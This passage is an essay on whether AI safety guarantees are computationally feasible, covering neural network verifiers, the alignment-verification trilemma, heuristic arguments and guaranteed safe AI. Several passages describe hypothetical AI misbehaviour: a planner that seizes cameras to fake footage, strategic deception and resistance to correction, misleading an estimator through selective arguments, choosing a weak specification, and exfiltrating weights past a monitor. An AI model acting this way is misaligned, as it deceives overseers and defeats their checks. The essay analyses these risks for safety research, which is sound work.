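Verifiers avoid most of this work by computing bounds. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and the output is max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x). If we compute a range for each neuron separately, we get 1 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, so we can conclude only that the output is between 0 and 2. If we instead keep each neuron as a linear function of x, we get (x + 1) − x, which is exactly 1. We can do this because both neurons are always on. When a neuron could be on or off, the verifier uses a linear approximation, and if the resulting bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into two cases. Splitting on k neurons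 can produce 2^k cases, so the worst-case time is still exponential.

The tool that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods and runs them on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The competition had 553 networks and 3,618 properties to prove or refute, each with a time limit.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to verify |
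|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Two safety conditions hold in every state of a bounded space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows a given rule throughout a range of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | No tiny change to a given image changes its label |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | No small change to a given image, from one pixel to all of them, changes its label |

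The original verification runs for ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, except for some that never finished. The time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds per property.

How often verifiers succeed depends heavily on the network. Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled about 95% of the 60,000 cases and timed out on 2,994. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks.

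In one of these tests, each of an image's 3,072 colour values could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Counting only whole steps, that allows up to about 10^2147 versions of each image. For 66% of the images, the verifier proved that the network labels every version correctly. It ran out of time on 6.6%, and the network mislabelled either the original or some altered version of the rest. A wider network of the same design was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of them. When the permitted changes were four times as large, widening the network made almost no difference to the share of timeouts.

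Kaulen trained these classifiers with methods meant to make their robustness provable, so they aren't typical. Even so, Kaulen calls exact verification a major bottleneck for further progress. The competition, by contrast, makes verification look harder than it usually is, because several benchmarks leave out images that a simple method can already handle.

None of this comes close to verifying a large language model. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, and a trillion-parameter model is more than ten million times larger. The benchmark closest to the developer's problem is safeNLP. One of its tasks is to prove that a classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, even if the user rephrases them. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The tools then verify a network with about 4,000 parameters on a box that contains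 the numbers for several paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any paraphrase that falls outside the box.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and one benchmark contains counterexamples designed to be hard to find. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, but deployed networks round their results, so a proof can miss an input that is unsafe only because of rounding.

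### Does tolerating a few failures help?

Verification can be proved coNP-complete even for a developer who accepts any failure rate below some small ε, but the standard proof works only if ε is smaller than 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits. A single bad input already gives a failure rate of 2^(−m), so this proof covers only the case where no failures are allowed. For the 16,000-bit prompts in the verifier example, ε would have to be below 2^(−16,000).

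With a tolerance of one in a billion, the same proof covers only formulas with at most 29 variables, because 2^(−30) is less than one in a billion. A computer can solve those by trying every setting of the variables, of which there are at most 537 million. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that achieving this tolerance is intractable.

Deciding whether the failure rate is above or below an exact threshold can still be very hard, since it may require counting the bad inputs. But the developer can leave a gap between the rates that the verifier must accept and those it must reject. About 30 billion random prompts are then enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from two in a billion, with roughly 98% confidence.

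A capable AI system or a determined attacker will look for the rare input on which a safeguard fails, so a pessimist can object that averages are the wrong standard. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every prompt, but not a verifier that works on every network, because the developer chooses which network to deploy and can retrain or discard one that the verifier can't handle. The argument for such a verifier would be stronger if an AI system could influence its own training or design its successor, since it might then choose weights that are hard to verify.

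### Are safe models too rare to find?

Another pessimistic argument is that safe models are so rare that training will never find one. Its most extreme form, that safe weights have measure zero (randomly chosen weights are safe with probability zero), is false for ordinary networks with bounded inputs. A network that is safe with some margin stays safe when its weights change slightly. For example, suppose the tiny network wx + b, with x between 0 and 1, counts as safe if its output is always positive. It is safe when w = 0 and b = 1, and it stays safe whenever w is between −0.4 and 0.4 and b is between 0.6 and 1.4, because the output is then at least 0.2.

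A weaker version of the argument counts functions. The count is poor evidence of what programmers or training algorithms will find, because neither chooses functions at random. Of the 2^1,024 yes-or-no functions of 10 bits, only one always answers "safe", which is about one in 10^308. The function that checks whether two five-bit numbers are equal is just as rare, but a programmer can write it in one line.

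To rule out anything interesting, an impossibility theorem about alignment also has to require that the model stay useful. Without that requirement, it is false that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a model that none of them can make safe. The list could include replacing the model with a program that refuses every request, which works on every model.

### The trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a verifier can't have all three of the following properties:

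- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- completeness: it certifies every aligned system;
- tractability: it runs in time polynomial in the number of parameters.

Agarwal gives examples of methods that have two of the three properties of soundness, completeness and speed. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but slow. A method that only computes bounds is sound and fast but often can't decide. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast but not sound.

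If P ≠ NP, Katz and colleagues' theorem implies that verifying ReLU networks is intractable. Rice's theorem requires no such assumption, but it applies to programs with unlimited time and memory. It states that no program can decide a non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs of this kind compute. Agarwal acknowledges that a language model with a fixed context window and finite precision isn't such a program, so for these models the intractability result depends on P ≠ NP.

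Agarwal gives a second argument that is supposed to hold even if P = NP. A fast verifier can test only polynomially many inputs, and a misaligned system might behave exactly like an aligned one on all of them. This is correct if the verifier can only run the system and look at its outputs, as in the hidden-string argument about oracles. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so it can examine the weights as well as run tests. If P = NP, a fast exact verifier exists for networks with finite precision and a maximum prompt length, so the second argument fails for them.

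Agarwal's own example shows the problem. A system with parameter θ takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x > θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal writes that even a verifier with an oracle for NP can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without testing an input between them. But a verifier that has the system can read θ and compare it with 0.05. Even a verifier that can't read θ needs only one test, at x = 0.05, where the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

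Agarwal also shows that after n tests, a sound verifier must reject the aligned systems whose θ lies in some interval of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.05 for nine tests. The proof sets the threshold for alignment after the verifier has chosen its tests, so the result covers only verifiers that aren't given the property they are checking.

An experiment in the paper has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. A method that computes a separate range for each neuron could certify a region covering 49% of the square, but not the whole square. Agarwal attributes this to the limit on tests. However, 32 neurons divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so a program could check whether the property holds almost instantly by evaluating the network at the corners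 of every piece. The method failed because its bounds were too loose, or perhaps because the property was false, since the network was only 95% accurate.

For a verifier that can read the weights of a bounded network, the trilemma therefore depends on P ≠ NP. Completeness is probably the easiest property to give up, because a developer whose network is safe but unverifiable can train another one. Agarwal advises anyone who makes a safety claim to state which of the three properties is missing and which inputs the claim covers. This advice is sound whether or not the second argument works.

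### Agreement takes communication

Some pessimistic theorems don't depend on P ≠ NP because they are about the number of bits communicated, not the number of computation steps. Suppose two people are evaluating an AI system's plan whose true score is (x + y)/2. The first person knows x and the second knows y, and each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before they talk, the first expects a score of x/2 + 1/4 and the second expects y/2 + 1/4. A theorem of this kind would give a lower bound on the number of bits they must exchange for their expectations to always end up within 0.01 of each other.

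Each conversation is compatible with a set of values for x and a set of values for y. If the final expectations always differ by at most ε, the widths of these two sets add up to at most 4ε, which is 0.04 here. One conversation can then cover at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of all pairs (x, y), so there must be at least 2,500 possible conversations. Eleven bits allow only 2,048, so the two people need at least 12 bits.

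Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies the same problem for N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, every two of them have expectations within ε of each other on every objective. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, any method of reaching agreement takes at least

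Ω(M·N²·log(1/ε))

bits. Take 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the agents would need about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. Computers can exchange that much in a moment. But if all the agents were people and each sent an equal share, at one yes-or-no answer every five seconds, they would need about 38 days without a break.

The number of objectives matters most when it grows exponentially. If the agents needed a separate objective for every possible 16,000-bit prompt, they could never finish agreeing on them. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives instead.

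The barriers to proving P ≠ NP don't affect this kind of theorem. Even if both people in the example had unlimited computing power and access to any oracle, 11 bits would allow only 2,048 conversations. The number of bits needed is the same for every oracle, so a relativizing proof can establish it. The theorems about verifiers that only see outputs are similarly unconditional because they count tests.

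This is a worst-case bound, though. It holds for some objectives and beliefs, but people's actual objectives overlap a great deal. Someone who doesn't want a model to explain how to make a nerve agent in response to one prompt will almost never want it to in response to another. The bound also concerns agreement between agents, which isn't the same as safety, because they could all agree on a bad objective.

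Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. For two such agents with a single objective and very loose requirements, the formula gives around 10^(10^13) basic operations. That number is an upper bound for one particular method, so it doesn't show that agreement is hard.

A separate result does give a lower bound for methods based on sampling. If the agents' beliefs differ by only a small amount ν, for instance about a rare disaster, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start talking. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in the objective its developers reward, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. The theorem supports this only for agents who have to discover rare situations by sampling, not for a developer who can find them by examining how the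 system works.

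## Whether the method or its formalization is at fault

A guarantee can be no more probable than a statement it implies. Anyone who shares Aaronson's 96% confidence that P ≠ NP should therefore give at most 4% to a guarantee that implies P = NP, such as the existence of a fast verifier that is right about every network. They could give up to 96% to a guarantee that implies P ≠ NP, such as a limit on an AI's ability to forge signatures.

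A cap of 4% matters, whereas one of 96% hardly does, but the 4% figure changes with new results. In about a month, the cap on the verifier rose from 3% to 5% as Aaronson reacted to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then fell to 4% as he reacted to the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A proof of P ≠ NP would lower it to zero.

The rule requires only that the two probabilities be consistent. A developer who is 60% confident in the verifier and 4% confident that P = NP has to change one of these numbers, and could in principle change either. Suppose the verifier has been right about all 10,000 networks the developer tried. This is some evidence that it is right about every network, and so that P = NP. But it supports at least as well the narrower claim that the verifier is right about networks like these, which has no known bearing on P versus NP, and most of the developer's confidence should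 be in that narrower claim.

### What the cap applies to

The cap applies to G, which is usually not what the developer ultimately cares about. Let S be the claim that a particular model is safe to deploy. Then

Pr(S) = Pr(S | G)·Pr(G) + Pr(S | not G)·Pr(not G).

Doubt about G is a reason to doubt the method only to the extent that the method depends on G. Suppose Pr(G) is 4% and G guarantees S. If S still has a 90% chance when G is false, Pr(S) is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.9, or about 90%. If S can't be true without G, Pr(S) is 4%.

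A verifier that is wrong about some networks can still be right about the one a company deploys, so a company that uses it only on its own models barely needs G. A regulator does need G if it promises to license every safe network that anyone submits, license no unsafe ones, and decide quickly even on the largest. If no fast exact verifier exists, the regulator will break this promise on some possible submission.

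### The case against the formalization

A guarantee about every network covers many that no developer will encounter, perhaps including all those constructed gate by gate for hardness proofs. If so, the difficulty may come entirely from requiring the guarantee to hold for every network. ARC had a related problem with its no-coincidence conjecture, which it reworded when earlier versions turned out to depend on facts about random circuits unrelated to explanations.

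A commenter on *My research methodology* (2021), ARC founder Paul Christiano's post about his approach to such questions, pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse at once, yet anyone could reliably make money by betting that real bridges won't. Another replied that this bet is good only because engineers know how to design a bridge that stands up, and nobody can yet do the same for advanced AI. The history of bridges partly supports both commenters. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut this to under 0.4% per decade. The failure rate among all possible designs is a poor guide to the failure rate among those people build, especially when the builders understand their work well.

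Restricting a guarantee to realistic networks can also become a way to excuse the verifier's failures. A guarantee that covers only "networks on which the verifier is right" is true but useless. People must be able to check the restriction without relying on the verifier, as with "networks that this training procedure produced from this data".

Finding out whether a hard case is realistic also takes work. Christiano once considered a model that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, which would have defeated one of his proposed methods. This case turned out to be impossible, because the simulated world would have to include the computer running the simulation. Christiano still went back to changing the method, rather than keeping it and dropping the worst case, because the same difficulty arose in a more realistic version where the model reasons about parts of the world in terms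 unfamiliar to people.

### The case against the method

Training and planning are both searches, so they can find hard cases even when those cases are extremely rare. In Christiano's main example, an AI system predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating.

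Suppose one plan in a billion secretly takes control of the cameras and produces fake footage that looks better than any honest result. A developer who tests 1,000 random plans has about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing such a plan. A system that searches ten billion random plans has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one, and it will rank that plan above all the honest ones. A guarantee about the average plan would still be true, but it wouldn't protect the developer from this. The developer needs a guarantee about the worst plan, and if that guarantee implies something most experts doubt, the method has a real problem.

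Christiano therefore rejects an alignment method if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no such story. He acknowledged that the task might be as hard as P versus NP, but thought that theoretical problems are surprisingly rarely that hard. Even if it were, he thought the task would be worth working on, since people who failed to settle P versus NP still learned a lot about why it is difficult.

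This standard is less demanding than a complexity theorist's worst case. A theorist may choose any circuit, whereas Christiano's hard case must be consistent with what we know about the world. A network built gate by gate from a 3-SAT formula wouldn't count unless someone could explain how training might produce it. But nobody can make a story about the world as precise as a circuit. Christiano compares this to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security.

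Worst-case analysis is appropriate when someone may have built the network to be hard to check. A company that downloads weights from a stranger can't assume anything about how they were produced, and neither can a regulator.

### Evidence short of a proof

Sometimes the implication counts against neither the method nor its formalization. This is clearest when experts believe Q anyway. It can also happen when Q is out of reach of proof, because a developer can have good reasons to believe something unproven. Christiano doesn't expect a literal proof of safety for any method. At best he expects some convincing arguments and several years of people trying and failing to find a plausible way for the method to go wrong.

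*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies how such arguments work in mathematics. Its main tool is to treat two events as independent until someone points out a connection. Around 10,000, about one number in nine is prime, so if we assume independence, x and x + 2 should both be prime for about one x in 85. But if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. With all the known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30%, to one in 65.

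The same reasoning fails badly for x and x + 1. The initial estimate is again one in 85, but one of the two numbers is always even, so they are never both prime when x is greater than 2. Someone who hasn't noticed this can't tell from the estimate that it is wrong.

These arguments can also apply to questions about circuits that nobody can answer by calculation. One example is whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a circuit that cryptographers use to scramble data into 256 bits, output all zeros. Checking this directly could require running the circuit on all 2^256 inputs. If each input independently has a 2^(−256) chance of producing all zeros, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

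Christiano and colleagues want a program that assesses such arguments. A proof checker has to return "don't know" until it receives a valid proof. Their heuristic estimator would take a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and always return a best estimate. The estimate would change only when someone adds a relevant argument. Since the estimator may be wrong about some circuits, its existence wouldn't by itself put any coNP problem in NP.

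So far nobody has a satisfactory estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties an estimator should have, and they know of none with all six. One property is that its estimate of X + Y equals the sum of its estimates of X and Y. The estimator they designed for circuits sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. Neyman continued this work in a thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). AISI asks for heuristic arguments that a machine can check, even if no person can understand them.

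A heuristic estimate would also need careful handling in a safety case. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, the estimated rate of 10^(−18) doesn't allow for an overlooked connection between the conditions. If there is a 1% chance that they nearly always occur together, the expected rate is about 10^(−8), which is ten billion times higher. Nearly all the risk comes from the argument being wrong, so a developer gains more from looking for missed connections than from lowering the estimate.

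Someone who chooses which arguments to present can also mislead an estimator without making a false claim. Suppose we want the sum of 1,000 numbers, of which 500 are +1 and 500 are −1, and the estimator starts at 0. An AI system proves only that 400 particular numbers are +1. The estimate rises to 400. Christiano and colleagues expect every estimator to have some version of this weakness. Heuristic arguments are therefore safer when the developer decides which ones to look for, or when a second AI system has a reason to supply what the first left out.

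### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers think powerful AI systems need more than informal arguments and tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

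This need not require the impossible exact verifier. The verifier can reject some safe plans, and it only has to deal with the plans it receives. A good choice of what to verify also helps. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by supporters of the idea, describes running a capable but unproven controller alongside a simple backup. Suppose an AI system flies a drone, and the backup can land it from any height above 10 metres. The verifier repeatedly checks that the drone will stay above that height for the next two steps, rather than proving that the whole flight is safe. If the wind can change in ten ways at each step, a flight of 1,000 steps has 10^1000 possible courses, while two steps have 100. The check is therefore much easier, and as long as the system repeats it in time, the drone can always land.

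Learned certificates are another way to make checking easier. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, that aims to use them for systems such as power grids. One type of certificate is a function that assigns each state of the grid a number that always falls as the grid runs. This proves that the grid settles down, much as friction guarantees that a pendulum will come to rest. Finding the function is hard, so an AI system does it, and checking it is much easier. Proving that every safe controller has a short certificate could require proving NP = coNP, but the programme needs certificates only for controllers that someone wants to use.

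Critics mostly object to the gap between the formal model and the world, rather than to the open complexity questions. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points out that the proofs concern a simplified model of the world. Engineers could guarantee that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but not that the lander would survive the landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a verifier of this kind only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

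Supporters reply that a world model can be vague as long as it is right. It can state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature, and a monitor can hand control to a backup system if the real readings reach 50. They also deny promising certainty. A proof might show that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A weaker proof might show only that an estimate would approach a valid bound with enough computing time, so nobody could fully trust the estimate at any particular moment.

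The monitor is a good answer for problems that develop slowly, such as overheating, but not for a single irreversible action, such as sending a model's weights to an outside address, because the weights are gone by the time the monitor detects the error. Complexity theory can't resolve this disagreement, because the world model could still be wrong even if P = NP and computers could find every certificate in a second.

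### Four questions to ask in order

A developer whose guarantee turns out to imply a famous open statement can work through these questions:

1. Do most experts believe the statement? If so, the implication counts against neither the method nor the formalization.
2. If they doubt it, does the implication still hold when the guarantee covers only networks that training could produce? If not, the formalization is at fault.
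3. If it does hold, or nobody knows, would a weaker guarantee without the implication still support the safety claim? If so, the formalization is again at fault, and the developer should try to establish the weaker guarantee.
4. If nothing weaker will do, does the obstacle matter at the sizes that the developer will deploy? An exponential running time can be affordable on small systems. If the obstacle does matter, the method is at fault.

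The answers can go out of date. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have passed the first question easily in September 2026, but by November it had been disproved.

### A certificate for a failure rate of one in a million

Suppose a developer wants to publish certificates of reliability, and starts with the guarantee "every network has a certificate that its failure rate is below one in a million". Taken literally, this is false, since some networks fail more often than that. The developer presumably means that some fast deterministic checker accepts at least one short certificate for each network below that rate, and rejects every certificate for all other networks. The table lists this version and four weaker or narrower ones.

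| What the checker has to do | What its existence would imply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates below one in a million from all others, for every network | NP = coNP | Widely doubted |
| Accept below one in a million and reject above two in a million, for every network | NEXP ⊄ P/poly | Widely believed, unproved |
| The same, but with random bits | Nothing open | Proved |
| Certify a far lower rate, for most networks from one training procedure | No known answer to an open question | Unknown |
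| Certify a far lower rate for one particular network | Nothing | Depends on finding the certificate |

The original version implies NP = coNP because of its sharp threshold. Given a circuit C with 29 input bits, we can build a circuit D with 30. When the extra bit is 0, D fails on exactly 1,073 inputs that we choose in advance. When the extra bit is 1, D runs C on the other 29 bits. D has 1,073,741,824 possible inputs, so the threshold of one in a million is about 1,073.7 failures. If C is safe, D fails on 1,073 inputs and is below the threshold. If C fails on even one input, D fails on at least 1,074 and is above it. A certificate for D is therefore a certificate that C is safe. The same construction works at larger sizes, so every safe circuit would have a short certificate, which would imply NP = coNP.

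The formalization is at fault. D is within one input of the threshold because we put it there, and nobody expects training to put it there. The sharp threshold also doesn't help with safety, since no safety claim depends on the difference between 1,073 and 1,074 failures in a billion.

The developer can fix this by allowing the checker to either accept or reject when the failure rate is between one and two in a million. The existence of a deterministic checker of this kind would still prove that NEXP ⊄ P/poly, by the earlier argument about estimators that receive certificates, but most theorists believe that statement. If the checker may use random bits, it needs no certificate, because it can run the network on about 30 million random prompts and count the failures.

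Whether this is enough depends on the harm. A service with a billion prompts a day could have up to 2,000 failures a day. If a failure is a rude reply, the developer may well accept that. If a failure is usable instructions for a nerve agent, the rate has to be far lower, perhaps 10^(−15), which would mean one failure in about 2,700 years. In theory random testing still works, because 10^(−15) is a fixed number and the running time remains polynomial. In practice it would take about 3 × 10^16 prompts, or about 80,000 years of the service's traffic. Here there is no complexity barrier and the guarantee is still useless at the size that matters. (None of these rates covers prompts that an attacker chooses.)

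To certify such a low rate, the developer has to use the network's structure. A guarantee for most of the networks that one training procedure produces has no known link to an open question, so the evidence for or against it has to come from studying trained networks. ARC is betting that something like this guarantee holds. A developer deploying a single network can skip the general guarantee and look for a certificate for that network, which would be enough even if other networks had none.

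If the regulator promises to license every network that never fails, it can't weaken the guarantee in these ways, because hostile applicants may submit networks like those in the hardness proofs. The method is then at fault. The regulator could fix it by licensing only networks submitted with a valid certificate, and leaving applicants to build networks that have one.

### When proofs become cheap

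Until recently, "proving this would also prove P ≠ NP" was a good reason not to attempt a proof, but it is a weaker one now that AI systems have settled several similarly famous questions. Gasarch, on the blog Computational Complexity, cites press reports that OpenAI's mathematics project cost around $15 million. If that covers all 372 results from October, each cost about $40,000 on average. A link to an open statement that experts doubt still counts against a guarantee as much as before, because cheaper proofs don't make the statement more likely to be true.

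Proofs have become easier to produce, and this has already changed research plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for proving systems safe because general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann reports that the £18 million for that plan went into tools for producing and checking proofs. Ammann expects that as proofs grow, people's trust will rest increasingly on the specification and the assumptions around it, which are the parts people have to read.

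However easy proofs become to produce, Lean still can't confirm that a formal statement matches what people meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily the written and formal versions of an argument can differ when an AI system does the translating. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the written argument was wrong.

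They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version uses five and so proves slightly less. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Aaronson has no patience with people who seize on such minor discrepancies to deny that AI systems are solving famous problems.

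A developer who relies on a guarantee can ignore a mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof, because the guarantee depends on the Lean proof. A mismatch in the final statement or its definitions is much more serious. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that mathematicians have agreed on for more than a century. Even so, an audit of the recent proof examined the statement as well as rechecking all 175,187 modules, according to *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a scale for how thoroughly people have audited a Lean proof. "This model is safe" has no agreed formal statement. Suppose the formal version is that no single reply contains usable instructions for making a nerve agent. A model could satisfy it by spreading the instructions over five replies, each harmless on its own. The proof would be valid, but people would misunderstand what it guaranteed.

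Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, a task they show to be harder than deciding whether programs halt. This is another worst-case theorem, and the four questions apply to it too. It rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but not a few careful people checking one page of definitions.

Those people will still have to decide what they want the definitions to mean. Aaronson asks how anyone would formalize the claim that an AI will be nice and do what people want: "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write a specification that closely matches what its writers intended, and they suggest using several specifications at once.

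An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can make its task easier by choosing a weak specification. Developers should therefore settle the formal statement before the system starts on the proof, and review it again if the system proposes a change. Ammann wants tools that help with such reviews by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann also points out that anyone who receives a proof needs reason to believe it is about the system actually in use.
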